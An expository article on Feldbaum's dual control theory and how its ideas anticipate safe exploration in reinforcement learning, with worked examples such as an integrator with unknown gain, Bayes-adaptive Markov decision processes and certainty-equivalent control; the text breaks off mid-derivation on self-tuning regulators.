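# Dual control theory as a forerunner of safe exploration in reinforcement learning

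## Controlling a system while learning how it behaves

Dual control theory is a branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose properties are not fully known at the start, so that each action both steers the system and yields information about it. The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum described and named the problem in 1960. Åström (2020) writes in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, that control in Feldbaum's scheme should be "directing as well as investigating".

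Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, has the same difficulty. A learner must sometimes try actions that look inferior in order to find out what they do, and on a real machine some of those trials cause damage. Researchers use the term *safe exploration* for trying to learn without causing such damage. How far did dual control theory anticipate safe exploration, and which of its ideas did later researchers credit, rederive independently, or leave out?

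Researchers in the two fields have not always read each other's work. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe dual control as the idea now known in machine learning as Bayesian reinforcement learning. They write that specialists know the early work on making it computable, but that this work "has not found widespread attention".

### The parts of a control problem

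A driver who pulls out onto a wet road in a hire car does not know how strong the brakes are or how much grip the road gives. Pressing the pedal firmly a few times along an empty stretch will teach the driver most of this, though it takes some time and makes the ride less comfortable.

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, here the car's speed and its distance from the next traffic light. The *control input* is whatever the controller can set, here the pressure on the pedal. A *parameter* is a property of the system that affects how the state responds to the input, such as the strength of the brakes. *Noise* is the unpredictable disturbances that differ every time, such as gusts and bumps.

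Unknown parameters and noise both make the outcome of an action uncertain, but data can reduce only the uncertainty about the parameters, which is called *model uncertainty*. A driver who presses the brake pedal ten times learns a good deal about the brakes but nothing about the next gust of wind. Dual control is concerned with model uncertainty because experiments can reduce it.

A controller uses *feedback* if it observes the state before choosing each input (closed-loop control). Without feedback, it applies a sequence of inputs fixed in advance (open-loop control). *Regulating* a system means keeping its state close to a target. Engineers measure how well a controller regulates by assigning a *cost* to each step, often the squared distance from the target, and adding up the costs over a number of steps called the *horizon*.

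The value of testing a system depends on the horizon, or how long the controller will keep using it. A driver who will have a car for a week gains a lot by testing the brakes, while one who is returning it at the next corner gains nothing, even if the car, the road and the driver's ignorance are the same.

*Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a car that must estimate the friction of the road surface. To identify friction at large slip angles, where the tyres point well away from the direction of travel, the car needs more braking or driving torque than ordinary driving supplies. The method applies this extra torque while still following the driver's input, and it regulates the amount according to the available tyre force, energy efficiency and safety. This is *active learning*, because the controller chooses some of its actions partly for the information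 they will provide, which control engineers call *probing*. A car that estimated friction only from the driver's own braking would be learning *passively*.

### Policies and reinforcement learning

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Control engineers more often call it a controller or a control law, and much of the difference between control and reinforcement learning is similarly a matter of terminology. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, treat both fields as working on one problem, choosing actions in sequence so that a system behaves as desired. Control engineers minimise a cost, while reinforcement-learning researchers maximise a *reward*, which can be the cost with its sign reversed. Control engineers write the next state as a function of the present state and input, plus noise. Reinforcement learning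 usually models the system as a *Markov decision process*, in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Reinforcement-learning researchers also often use an endless horizon and a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each successive reward.

According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement learning developed largely inside simulators, which permit millions of trials and often impose no safety constraints. Control engineers designed for aircraft and factories, where stability and safety came first and optimality was often a luxury. Reinforcement learning researchers could be careless about exploration for a long time because a simulated robot that falls over can simply be restarted.

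In reinforcement learning, the tension between performing and learning is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. The corresponding notion in *adaptive control*, the part of control engineering that adjusts controllers from data as they run, is *persistent excitation*, which requires the inputs to vary enough to identify the unknown parameters from the data. This variation may make regulation worse. Vernade and colleagues note that many adaptive controllers regulate well without persistent excitation, because they learn only as much about the system as the control objective requires. An unknown parameter is therefore not by itself a reason to experiment.

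### Safe exploration

Amodei and colleagues made safe exploration one of the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They define exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. Such actions are dangerous because the agent does not understand their consequences well. A robot helicopter may fly into the ground, or an agent may reach a state it cannot return from.

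Standard exploration methods made no attempt to avoid dangerous actions. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random every so often, and R-max treats untried actions as if they were good. Yet a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. Someone who wants to learn about tigers, for example, needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Designers can also hard-code a rescue, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that it would work for an agent running a power grid.

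Definitions of safe exploration vary in breadth. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Its example is self-driving cars, whose makers improve the software with data from cars already on the road. The paper discusses two accidents in which the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding of probable cause centred on the lack of adequate safety measures around the cars, not on the technical failures. On this reading, much of safe exploration depends on how a company runs its tests.

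The technical literature defines safe exploration more narrowly and strictly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the learner to satisfy its constraints despite its uncertainty, and also to visit the uncertain regions where the informative data lie. The constraints must hold in every episode of learning, including the first. Many earlier algorithms for constrained problems guaranteed only that the final policy would comply, and could break the constraints during learning. Vignola and colleagues also point out that the problem is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, since no policy can then be certified as safe. Their algorithm therefore starts from a rough model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound.

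Many reinforcement learners work in episodes and return to a familiar starting point after each one. Klenske and Hennig study the harder case of a single continuing run, in which the controller cannot count on getting back to known states and has to explore carefully to avoid disaster. Factories and aircraft are usually in this situation, which is the one dual control theory addressed.

### An integrator with unknown gain

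The simplest system that shows all of this has one state, one input and one unknown parameter:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k) + e(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the input and e(k) is the noise. The parameter b, the *gain*, sets how far and in which direction a unit of input moves the state. Engineers call such a system an integrator because its state adds up the effects of all past inputs and noise. A shower with an unlabelled tap behaves roughly like this, if x is the difference from a comfortable temperature and u is the turn of the tap. The bather doesn't know how strongly the tap acts or which way is hot.

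Åström uses this system in the slides to explain dual control, and Åström and Helmersson computed its optimal control law in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). Let the noise be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the state start at x = 1. The aim is to keep x² small. There is no penalty on the input, so the only reason to avoid a large one is its effects on x. The gain is constant but unknown. The controller's *belief* about the gain, its probability distribution over the possible values, is Gaussian with mean 0.1 and variance 10.

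The standard deviation of this belief is about 3.2, so gains of 3 and −3 are both quite plausible. The probability that b is negative is about 49 per cent, which gives the controller almost no basis for choosing which way to push.

A controller that always chose u = 0 would let the noise accumulate, so the expected value of x² would grow by 1 at every step and the expected cost over ten steps would be 65. A controller that knew a nonzero b could cancel the whole deviation at each step with u = −x/b, leaving only the latest noise and an expected cost of 10 over ten steps. Learning b can therefore save at most 55, and any cost incurred while learning it reduces that saving.

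### What one observation teaches

After applying an input u, the controller measures the state change z = b·u + e, where b is the gain and e is noise with variance Q. Dividing by u gives z/u = b + e/u, a measurement of the gain whose error has variance Q/u². A larger input makes this measurement more precise because the gain's effect is larger relative to the noise.

To combine the reading with the earlier belief, Bayes' rule weights each by the inverse of its variance. If the belief had mean m and variance s², the new belief is again Gaussian, with

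new mean = (s²·u·z + m·Q) / (u²s² + Q)

new variance = s²Q / (u²s² + Q)

Klenske and Hennig give these formulas for a slightly more general scalar system. The variance formula is easier to interpret as a reciprocal: 1/(new variance) = 1/s² + u²/Q. Each step adds u²/Q to the controller's information, so doubling the input quadruples the information gained. An input of zero adds none, however often the controller repeats it.

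The measured change z affects the new mean but not the new variance, so a controller can calculate in advance exactly how much any input will reduce the variance, though not what the new mean will be. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) write the update, for noise variance 1, as a random shift in the mean whose variance equals this reduction. With s² = 10 and an input of size 1, the variance falls by 9.09, so the controller should expect its estimate of the gain to shift by about 3 in either direction.

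Suppose that the true gain is 2 and the first noise term is 0.2. An input of −1 takes the state from 1 to −0.8. The mean of the belief about the gain rises from 0.1 to 1.65, the variance drops to 0.91, and the probability of a negative gain falls from 49 per cent to about 4 per cent. With an input of −0.1 and the same noise, the input's effect of −0.2 cancels the noise and the state stays at 1. The variance falls only to 9.09, and the mean slips to 0.09, slightly further from the true gain.

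The larger input has its price. Before the controller acts, the expected value of x² after the first step is

(1 + 0.1u)² + 10u² + 1

The term 10u² comes from model uncertainty and grows with the square of the input. The final 1 comes from noise, and no input can change it.

| First input u | Variance of the belief about b afterwards | Expected x² after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
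| −0.1 | 9.09 | 2.08 |
| −0.5 | 2.86 | 4.40 |
| −1 | 0.91 | 11.81 |
| −2 | 0.24 | 41.64 |

In this table, the input with the lowest loss at the next step gives no information about the system. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a course at the Technical University of Denmark, calls the conflict between regulation and estimation the "fundamental paradox of adaptive control" because good regulation requires small signals and good estimation requires large ones.

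The cost x² penalizes large deviations but does not forbid them. To illustrate safe exploration, the example needs a limit, such as requiring x to stay between −5 and 5. With an input of zero, the chance of crossing the limit at the first step is about 1 in 30,000, and with an input of −1 it is about 1 in 7. A designer who tolerates a chance of 1 in 1,000 has to keep the first input between about −0.25 and 0.25, so the variance of the gain estimate falls only from 10 to about 6. These probabilities all assume that the initial belief is correct. If the true gain were 30, which is extremely unlikely under that belief, even an input of 0.25 would move the state by 7.5, past the limit.

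## Feldbaum's dual control problem and its exact solution

Alexander Feldbaum (1913–1969) was born in Yekaterinoslav, now Dnipro in Ukraine, and worked in Moscow. *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, a biographical page of Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, credits him with explaining the general problem of optimal control to the mathematicians around Lev Pontryagin, who answered it with the maximum principle, now one of the field's central theorems. Feldbaum won a State Prize in 1953 for work on analog computers. He also founded a laboratory for "search and self-adjusting systems", where his group built machines that found the best settings of several inputs by trying them out. The laboratory dealt with systems that the engineer did not know, whereas optimal control in its original form assumes a known system.

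### The four papers

Feldbaum set out dual control in four papers in the Soviet journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* between September 1960 and February 1961. In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) compared the basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control, and stated the problem of designing a statistically optimal closed-loop system.

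Feldbaum's diagram of the system explains the comparison with communication. *On the Theory of Nonparametric Control Systems* (Medvedev, 2013), a Russian paper that restates his scheme, shows a controller with three noisy channels. One brings it the target, another brings it the measured output, and the third carries the controller's input to the controlled object. A radio receiver has a similar task, since it must work out what the sender transmitted from a noisy signal. But the controller's input affects the output from which it learns, while a receiver cannot change what the sender transmits.

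The rest of the set-up is Bayesian, so Feldbaum described everything unknown by a probability distribution. A disturbance, whose behaviour depends on a vector of unknown constants, acts on the object, and the controller has a prior distribution for these constants. Each step has a loss that depends on the target and the output, and the total risk is the expected sum of these losses. Feldbaum allowed the controller to act at random, so its strategy gives a probability density for the next input, conditional on all earlier inputs and on the readings it has received. The task is to find the densities that minimise the total risk.

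Choosing the input at random can't do better than choosing the best single input, because the expected loss of a random input is a weighted average of the expected losses of the inputs it might produce. An optimal dual controller can therefore be deterministic and still experiment. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes less computation because it experiments at random instead of calculating which experiments are worth making.

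Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. II*, derived the optimal algorithm in general form, first for an open-loop system and then for a closed-loop one, and compared the two solutions. In the open-loop system, the controller can still learn about the target from noisy readings, but its actions don't affect these readings. In the closed-loop system, the controller also receives readings of the output, so its input partly determines how much the next reading reveals. In the chapter headings of his textbook, *Optimal control systems* (1965), Feldbaum calls the first case "independent (passive) storage of information" and the second, which is the only one that involves dual control, "active information storage".

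The worked examples in *Theory of dual control* (Feldbaum, January 1961) include an optimal controller for stabilising a linear object, judged by mean squared error, and one that searches for the lowest output of an object whose output is a parabola in the input. Finding the best air supply for a furnace is a problem of the second kind. Both too little and too much air waste fuel, and the operator can find the best setting only by running the furnace at settings on either side of it.

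Up to this point, the object in Medvedev's account of the scheme has no memory. Its output depends only on the present input and disturbance, and earlier inputs matter only through what the controller has learned. Feldbaum (1961), in *Dual control theory. IV*, extended the algorithm to objects with memory and with several inputs and outputs. With memory, a bad experiment also affects later steps, as it does in any single continuing run.

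Feldbaum then studied systems that change while the controller is learning. In *On optimal control of Markov processes*, Feldbaum (1962) found that an optimal controller stores new information while its older information loses value. In *On a class of dual control learning systems*, Feldbaum (1964) applied the scheme to learning and described control as combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the plant to the required state.

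### From unknown parameters to a known system

The exact solution rests on a change of viewpoint that turns a system with unknown properties into a larger system with known ones. The integrator with unknown gain, again with noise of variance 1, is enough to show it:

x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k) + e(k)

The first step is to add the unknown gain b to the state. Because b is constant, its state equation is b(k+1) = b(k). The enlarged system has no unknown parameters, but the controller can observe only half of its state. The input now multiplies a state variable, so the enlarged system is nonlinear even where the physical one is linear, as Klenske and Hennig stress.

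Second, replace the half that the controller cannot observe by what it believes about it. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, defines the *hyperstate* as the probability distribution of the state given all measurements so far. For the integrator, with a Gaussian belief about the gain, the hyperstate is just three numbers: the position x, the mean m and the variance s². If the controller applies an input u, the position moves and Bayes' rule updates the belief as before:

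x′ = x + m·u + √(1 + s²u²)·ε

m′ = m + [s²u / √(1 + s²u²)]·ε

s′² = s² / (1 + s²u²)

where ε is a single random draw from the standard normal distribution. The gain b has dropped out of these equations. Its uncertainty and the noise have merged into ε, and the same ε moves both the state and the mean, because the controller learns about the gain from the movement of the state. A controller that knows its own hyperstate therefore knows the odds of every hyperstate that might come next.

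Third, solve the known system by *dynamic programming*, Richard Bellman's method of working backwards from the last step. Let V_k(x, m, s²) be the lowest expected cost from step k to the end for a controller that holds this hyperstate. Then

V_k(x, m, s²) = min over u of E[ x′² + V_{k+1}(x′, m′, s′²) ]

with V equal to zero after the last step. This is the Bellman equation of the dual control problem. In Åström's general version an arbitrary probability distribution takes the place of the three numbers.

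The equation shows why one action both directs and investigates. The input u affects the first term, the squared distance from the target after the next step. It also affects the second term, through the position it leaves the system in and through the variance s′², which shrinks as u grows. The controller chooses the u that minimizes the sum, with no separate testing mode and no separate reward for information. Reducing the variance helps only to the extent that it lowers later costs, so a measurement on the last step has no value, and neither does knowledge of a parameter that doesn't affect the cost.

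The same method also handles a gain that drifts. If the gain changes by a random amount with variance q at each step, the controller adds q to its variance after every update. Unless the controller keeps testing the gain, its estimate becomes less certain over time. Feldbaum found this loss of old information in 1962. Åström remarks that in theory constant parameters are as difficult as drifting ones.

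### The two-step problem

With one step left, there is nothing more to learn for, and the problem has a simple answer. The expected value of x² after an input u is

x² + 2xmu + (m² + s²)u² + 1

which is a quadratic in u. It is smallest at u = −mx/(m² + s²), and what remains is

1 + x²·s²/(m² + s²)

Ritschel notes that the optimal controller's last step is always the same as cautious control, which minimises only the expected cost of the next step.

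With two steps left, the controller has to choose its first input knowing that it will apply this formula afterwards, with whatever x, m and s² it then holds. Let the state start at 1 and the belief about the gain have variance 10, as before, but round the mean from 0.1 down to 0 to keep the algebra short. Substituting the three update equations gives the expected cost of both steps together:

4 + 10u² + E[ ε² / (1 + 10u²ε²) ]

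The 4 does not depend on the first input. The term 10u² is the cost of model uncertainty, as in the one-step case. The last term falls from 1 at u = 0 towards 0 as u grows, and this reduction is the only benefit of the experiment.

| Size of first input | Expected x² after step 1 | Expected x² after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 3.000 | 5.000 |
| 0.10 | 2.100 | 2.792 | 4.892 |
| 0.14 | 2.196 | 2.677 | 4.873 |
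| 0.20 | 2.400 | 2.531 | 4.931 |
| 0.50 | 4.500 | 2.196 | 6.696 |

The best first input has a size of about 0.14, and its sign makes no difference. A controller that looked only one step ahead would choose zero, which is worse than any small input in either direction. Because the mean is zero, the controller cannot predict which way the state will move, so the input serves only as an experiment. It saves only about 2.5 per cent because a single step remains in which to use the result. When more steps remain, each benefits from the same reading, and larger first inputs become worthwhile.

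Klenske and Hennig work through a similar two-step problem that also penalizes the input. They estimate the expected cost by averaging over many random draws of the gain and noise, and the resulting curve also has its two lowest points on either side of zero.

The last term prevents an elementary formula for the best u. The new mean m′ is random and appears squared in a denominator, so the controller has to average a ratio of polynomials over a Gaussian, and such averages have no elementary formula. The best u therefore has to be found by numerical search. A three-step problem is harder, because solving its first step requires the result of that search for every hyperstate the controller might reach. Each further step puts another average and another search around the previous ones. Ritschel compares the recursion with the one for a linear system with known parameters and quadratic cost,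 where each backward step gives another quadratic, so an engineer can continue by hand for any number of steps.

### How storage grows

If V has no formula, a computer has to store it as a table. With 100 grid points for each of the integrator's three numbers, the table has a million entries, which is easy today and was at least conceivable in 1970.

Åström considers a linear model of order n, in which the next output depends on the last n outputs and the last n inputs, each with its own unknown coefficient. The belief then consists of 2n means and a covariance matrix, and the hyperstate also includes the recent outputs and inputs. The hyperstate has 6 numbers for n = 1 and 17 for n = 2, so at the same resolution the table has 10¹² and 10³⁴ entries, respectively. Åström concluded that the equation could be solved numerically for one unknown parameter, or at most two.

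These counts are for the favourable case in which the belief stays Gaussian. This happens if the noise is Gaussian, the unknown coefficients enter linearly and the controller measures the state without error. If the measurements are also noisy, the exact belief is no longer Gaussian, as Klenske and Hennig point out, and a finite list of means and variances cannot describe it. The hyperstate then includes a whole probability density function, and V takes that function as an argument.

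Åström blames this difficulty for the despair that ended the great interest in nonlinear stochastic control during the 1960s. He quotes the control theorist W. M. Wonham, who argued in 1968 that the only cure for disturbances is fast feedback and large control forces, and that subtler control logic adds little once computing power and force are fixed. Wonham's argument fits a system whose parameters the engineer knows fairly well better than it fits the integrator, where a large force applied with the wrong sign of gain drives the state away from the target. Åström defended the theory more modestly, arguing that its solutions, though too computationally demanding to use, gave engineers insight into simpler controllers. Two decades later, *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) still described the optimal solution as fairly straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding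 to obtain.

### The cases that researchers did solve

Almost all the exact solutions concern one unknown gain. Åström lists three early ones. J. J. Florentin published the first in 1962, with the words "optimal probing" and "Bayesian" in its title. Torsten Bohlin, at an IBM laboratory in Sweden, solved a simple process with unknown gain in 1969, and Åström and Björn Wittenmark followed in 1971. Åström reports that the optimal controllers differed clearly from the simpler ones when the gain could change sign. As the gain passes through zero, a controller that treats its estimate as exact divides by a number close to zero and produces very large inputs, while a cautious one may do nothing for long periods. In simulations the dual controller avoided both failures.

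*A simple dual control problem with an analytical solution* (Sternby, 1976) gives a case that needs no numerical work. The system is a *Markov chain*, a process that jumps at random between a fixed set of states. It has four states, and its jump probabilities depend on the control. Sternby calculated the performance of the optimal law and compared it with that of several simpler laws. Because there are only four states, short sums over outcomes can replace the Gaussian averages that prevent a formula for the integrator.

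Åström and Helmersson's 1986 solution shows the most about what an optimal policy looks like. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* reviews the numerical difficulties with the Bellman equation and introduces a representation for comparing the competing control laws. This representation expresses the state in units of the noise and the mean gain in units of the gain's standard deviation. The optimal law then depends on two numbers instead of three, so it fits in a table of 10,000 entries and can be plotted as a single surface. The running example starts at a state of 1 and a mean gain of 0.03 in these units, well inside the region where the controller knows almost nothing about the gain.

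The surface has three regions. Where the estimate of the gain is accurate, the optimal law, the cautious law and the law that treats the estimate as exact all give the same input. Where the state is far from its target, the optimal law stays close to the cautious one, presumably because correcting a large error already takes an input large enough to be informative. Where the estimate is poor and the error is moderate, the optimal input is larger than the cautious one, and the extra input is probing. In a simulation, the gain varied by a factor of ten and changed sign partway through. The optimal law kept control throughout, jumping between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero.

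Under the optimal law, the controller therefore experiments when the state is near its target, where an experiment adds least to the cost, and acts conservatively when the state is far away. This behavior follows from a cost that grows with the square of the distance from the target, not from an explicit safety rule, and a different cost could give a different pattern. The law is also optimal only relative to the prior.

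### The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this construction, for a Markov decision process with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. A natural way to represent the learner's belief about these probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, stored as a table of counts n(s, a, s′) that record how often action a in state s has led to state s′. The table starts with a few imaginary observations that express the prior. The estimated probability of reaching s′ is its share of the counts for that state and action. After each transition, applying Bayes' rule means adding 1 to the corresponding count.

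Put the state and the counts together, and the result is again a decision process with known probabilities. Researchers call it the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, and its Bellman equation is

V(s, n) = max over a of Σ over s′ of [ n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a) ] · [ r + γ·V(s′, n⁺) ]

where n(s, a) is the total count for that state and action, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and n⁺ is the table after adding the new observation.

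A delivery robot choosing between two corridors shows how this works. The first corridor gets it to its destination on time on 60 per cent of trips. It has never tried the second, and its prior of one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives an estimate of 50 per cent. For a single trip, the known corridor is better. For two trips, the known corridor yields 1.2 punctual deliveries on average. Trying the new one first yields 0.5, plus 0.67 if the trial succeeds and the robot stays with it or 0.6 if it fails and the robot goes back, for an average total of 1.13. For three trips, trying the new corridor first is still worse, by 1.78 to 1.80. Extending the horizon to four trips, with nothing else changed, makes it better, by 2.43 to 2.40.

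Each element of this problem has a counterpart in Feldbaum's.

| | Integrator with unknown gain | Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller observes | Position x | State s |
| What it does not know | Gain b | Transition probabilities |
| Its belief | Mean m and variance s² | Counts n |
| Hyperstate | (x, m, s²) | (s, n) |
| Learning from an observation | Update of m and s² by Bayes' rule | Add 1 to one count |
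| Randomness of the next hyperstate | One Gaussian draw ε | Draw of s′ in proportion to the counts |
| Objective | Lowest expected sum of x² | Highest expected sum of discounted rewards |

The two differ only in the kind of system and the kind of belief. Feldbaum's general problem allows any prior and any loss, so the process with counts is a special case of it. Klenske and Hennig attribute the enlarged state jointly to Feldbaum, Duff (2002) and Poupart and colleagues (2006). They distinguish adding the unknown parameters themselves to the state, as in the first step of the derivation above, from adding the numbers that describe the belief about them, as in the second. They prefer adding the parameters when measurements are noisy, because a mean and variance then cannot describe the belief exactly, and any equation for those numbers would depend on the approximation chosen.

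With counts, each average is a finite sum and easy to compute, but the number of hyperstates still grows very quickly. With 5 states and 2 actions, each step can go 10 ways, so there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. Many of these share the same counts, but larger problems still have far too many distinct tables. Klenske and Hennig cite Poupart and colleagues for a solution by sampling in discrete state spaces, which requires considerable computation, and knew of no successful solution for continuous states over long horizons.

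Approximate methods mostly do without the table of values. Cervin's 1998 master's thesis at Lund, *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, applied reinforcement learning with function approximation, then also called neuro-dynamic programming, as a numerical method for a problem from control engineering. Cervin represented the value function over hyperstates with a small neural network and alternated between improving the policy and the network. For an integrator with a varying gain, the resulting controller performed much better than both the cautious controller and the one that treats its estimate as exact.

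A learner can also avoid computing the belief. Feldbaum's total risk is an average over all the systems that the prior allows, so a designer can draw many systems from the prior in a simulator and train one policy with memory to do well on average across them. If the memory is large enough and the training succeeds, the policy has to behave as though it were tracking the hyperstate, since no other use of the past would do better on that average. This approach needs less storage but more simulated trials. Without an explicit belief, the designer also can't easily check how uncertain the controller is before it acts.

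## Acting on the best estimate: certainty-equivalent control

The exact dual controller can almost never be computed for a real system. The simplest substitute is *certainty-equivalent control*, which estimates the unknown parameters from the data so far and acts as if the estimates were correct. It still learns from new data, but only passively, because it doesn't choose actions to improve its estimates.

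In the integrator with unknown gain, a controller that knew b would choose u = −x/b. The certainty-equivalent controller puts the mean m of its belief in place of b:

u = −x/m

With the state at 1 and a mean gain of 0.1, the law gives u = −10. If the gain really were 0.1, this input would bring the state to zero, apart from noise. But the belief has variance 10, and a gain of 3 would send the state to −29, while a gain of −3 would send it to 31. The expected value of x² after the step is

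(1 − 0.1·10)² + 10·10² + 1 = 1001

against 2 for doing nothing. If x has to stay between −5 and 5, the chance of breaking that limit at the first step is about 87 per cent.

From state x, with a belief of mean m and standard deviation s, the certainty-equivalent input makes the expected square of the next state 1 + x²·(s/m)². Doing nothing makes it 1 + x², so the certainty-equivalent input is better at the next step only if s is smaller than the absolute value of m. When the estimate is good, the certainty-equivalent law is hard to improve on. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, uncertainty adds 1 per cent of x² to the expected square, and halving the standard deviation cuts that addition to a quarter.

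The input of −10 also provides a lot of information about the gain, although the controller did not choose it for that purpose. Suppose again that the true gain is 2 and the first noise term is 0.2. The state jumps from 1 to −18.8, the estimate of the gain moves to 1.98, and its variance falls from 10 to 0.01. The next input, 9.5, brings the state back to 0.2 plus new noise.

Klenske and Hennig give the law for a cost that also penalises the input by U·u². For the integrator it becomes u = −m·x/(U + m²), and with U = 1 the first input shrinks from −10 to about −0.1. This reduction comes entirely from the penalty, since the formula does not include the variance of the belief, which is what would make a cautious controller reduce its input.

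### When the best estimate is enough

The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1956 that a planner with a quadratic cost can still choose the best first action after replacing uncertain future quantities with their expected values, and Henri Theil generalised the result in 1957. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) traces the term "certainty equivalence" to this economic literature.

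Take a shop that has 30 bags of flour, expects to sell 100 this week, and wants to end the week with neither a surplus nor a shortage. If it orders u bags and demand is d, its cost is (30 + u − d)². The expected cost is

(30 + u − 100)² + variance of demand

The order does not affect the variance, so the shop should order 70 bags whether its forecast is typically wrong by 5 bags or by 50. In the integrator, by contrast, the input multiplies the uncertainty, which adds s²u² to the expected cost. Under a quadratic cost, a controller can ignore uncertainty about a term that adds to the state, but not about a factor that multiplies its input. The shop's result also depends on the quadratic cost. If a shortage were worse than a surplus, the best order would depend on how uncertain demand was.

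The best-known case in engineering is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* problem. The system is linear with known parameters, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic, and the controller receives only noisy measurements of the state. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which corrects a prediction with each new measurement, and then applies to that estimate the gain that would be optimal if the state were known exactly. Engineers call this the *separation principle* because they can design the estimator and the control law separately.

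Certainty-equivalent control works because the controller knows its own inputs and can subtract their effect from every measurement. What remains to be estimated does not depend on those inputs. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that many early proofs assumed this without proving it. In discrete time the assumption is harmless, because each input depends only on earlier measurements. In continuous time, control and measurement influence each other without delay, so a proof has to rule out that a nonlinear controller could extract more information from the data.

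The principle covers an unknown state, with all the parameters known. It does not cover an unknown gain.

### Dual effect and neutral systems

A control input has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and the uncertainty that will remain later. A system is *neutral* if no input has a dual effect, so probing gains nothing. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem is neutral, but the integrator with unknown gain is not, because a larger input leaves less variance in the belief about the gain.

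The size of the flour shop's order may or may not affect what it learns about demand. If staff write down every request, including those they cannot fill, the shop learns the demand however much it ordered. If customers who find an empty shelf leave without asking, the shop sees only its sales, so it learns more about demand by ordering more.

*Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) uses the dual effect to distinguish two ways of using measurements. In the paper's terms, a "feedback" policy uses the measurements so far but does not anticipate later ones, so it can only learn passively. A "closed-loop" policy also takes account of the measurements still to come, so it can learn actively if the control has a dual effect.

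Their theorem covers systems with known linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and measurements that may be any function of the state and noise. For these systems, the certainty-equivalent law is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order, meaning that the covariance of the state estimate does not depend on earlier inputs. The theorem does not cover the integrator with unknown gain, because adding the gain to the state makes the dynamics nonlinear.

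The proof splits the expected future cost into the quadratic cost that a controller without uncertainty would face and the extra cost, β, of future estimation errors. If no input can change β, the controller can ignore it and the certainty-equivalent input is optimal, so this half of the theorem holds.

For the converse, Bar-Shalom and Tse supposed that the certainty-equivalent input was optimal for all weights. If β depended on the input, it would have to reach its minimum at the certainty-equivalent input. That input changes with the weight on the current input, while β does not, so they concluded that β could not depend on the input. Derpich and Yüksel found the gap in this argument. When the estimate of the state is zero, the certainty-equivalent input is zero for every weight, and β may well have its minimum there.

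Their counterexample has one state, initially Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and runs for three steps. The controller measures nothing at the first step and learns only the sign of the state at the second. The first certainty-equivalent input is therefore zero. The sign is most informative when positive and negative are equally likely, so an input of zero also makes the second measurement most useful. If only the input and noise of variance 1 change the state, its variance before the second measurement is 2. Learning the sign reduces the expected variance to 0.73 after an input of zero, but only to 1.41 after an input that moves the state by 2. The control therefore has a dual effect, but the certainty-equivalent law is still optimal for all weights.

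So a controller may be able to influence what it learns and still have no reason to probe.

Derpich and Yüksel also replaced the original condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse had required that no sequence of inputs affect the estimation error. The new condition requires only that the average covariance of the error be the same across a set of control policies that includes the optimal and the certainty-equivalent ones. In one of their examples, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a certain range and noisy outside it. An extreme input could push the state out of the range, so the 1974 condition fails. No sensible policy does this, so the certainty-equivalent law remains optimal.

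### Self-tuning regulators

A certainty-equivalent controller for an unknown system often arrives at the right control law even though it does not plan its learning. In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) analysed a controller that fits a linear model to past inputs and outputs by least squares at every step. It then applies the input that would minimise the variance of the next output if the model were correct. Engineers soon ran such *self-tuning regulators* on paper machines and ships.

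The surprise was that the regulator could work even when its estimates were systematically wrong. Åström explains why with the system

y(t+1) + a·y(t) = b·u(t) + e(t+1) + c·e(t)

where y is the output and the last term carries part of the previous step's noise forward. The regulator's model has no such term, so least squares attributes some of the carried-over noise to a and b, and the estimates â and b̂ are biased. The best control law is u = ((a − c)/b)·y, whereas the regulator applies u = (â/b̂)·y.

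Least squares chooses coefficients that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated with the data used for the predictions. The regulator always picks the input for which its model predicts an output of zero, so the prediction error is simply the next output. If the regulator settles down, each output must therefore be uncorrelated with the one before. Under the regulator's law the system follows

y(t+1) + d·y(t) = e(t+1) + c·e(t), with d = a − b·(â/b̂)

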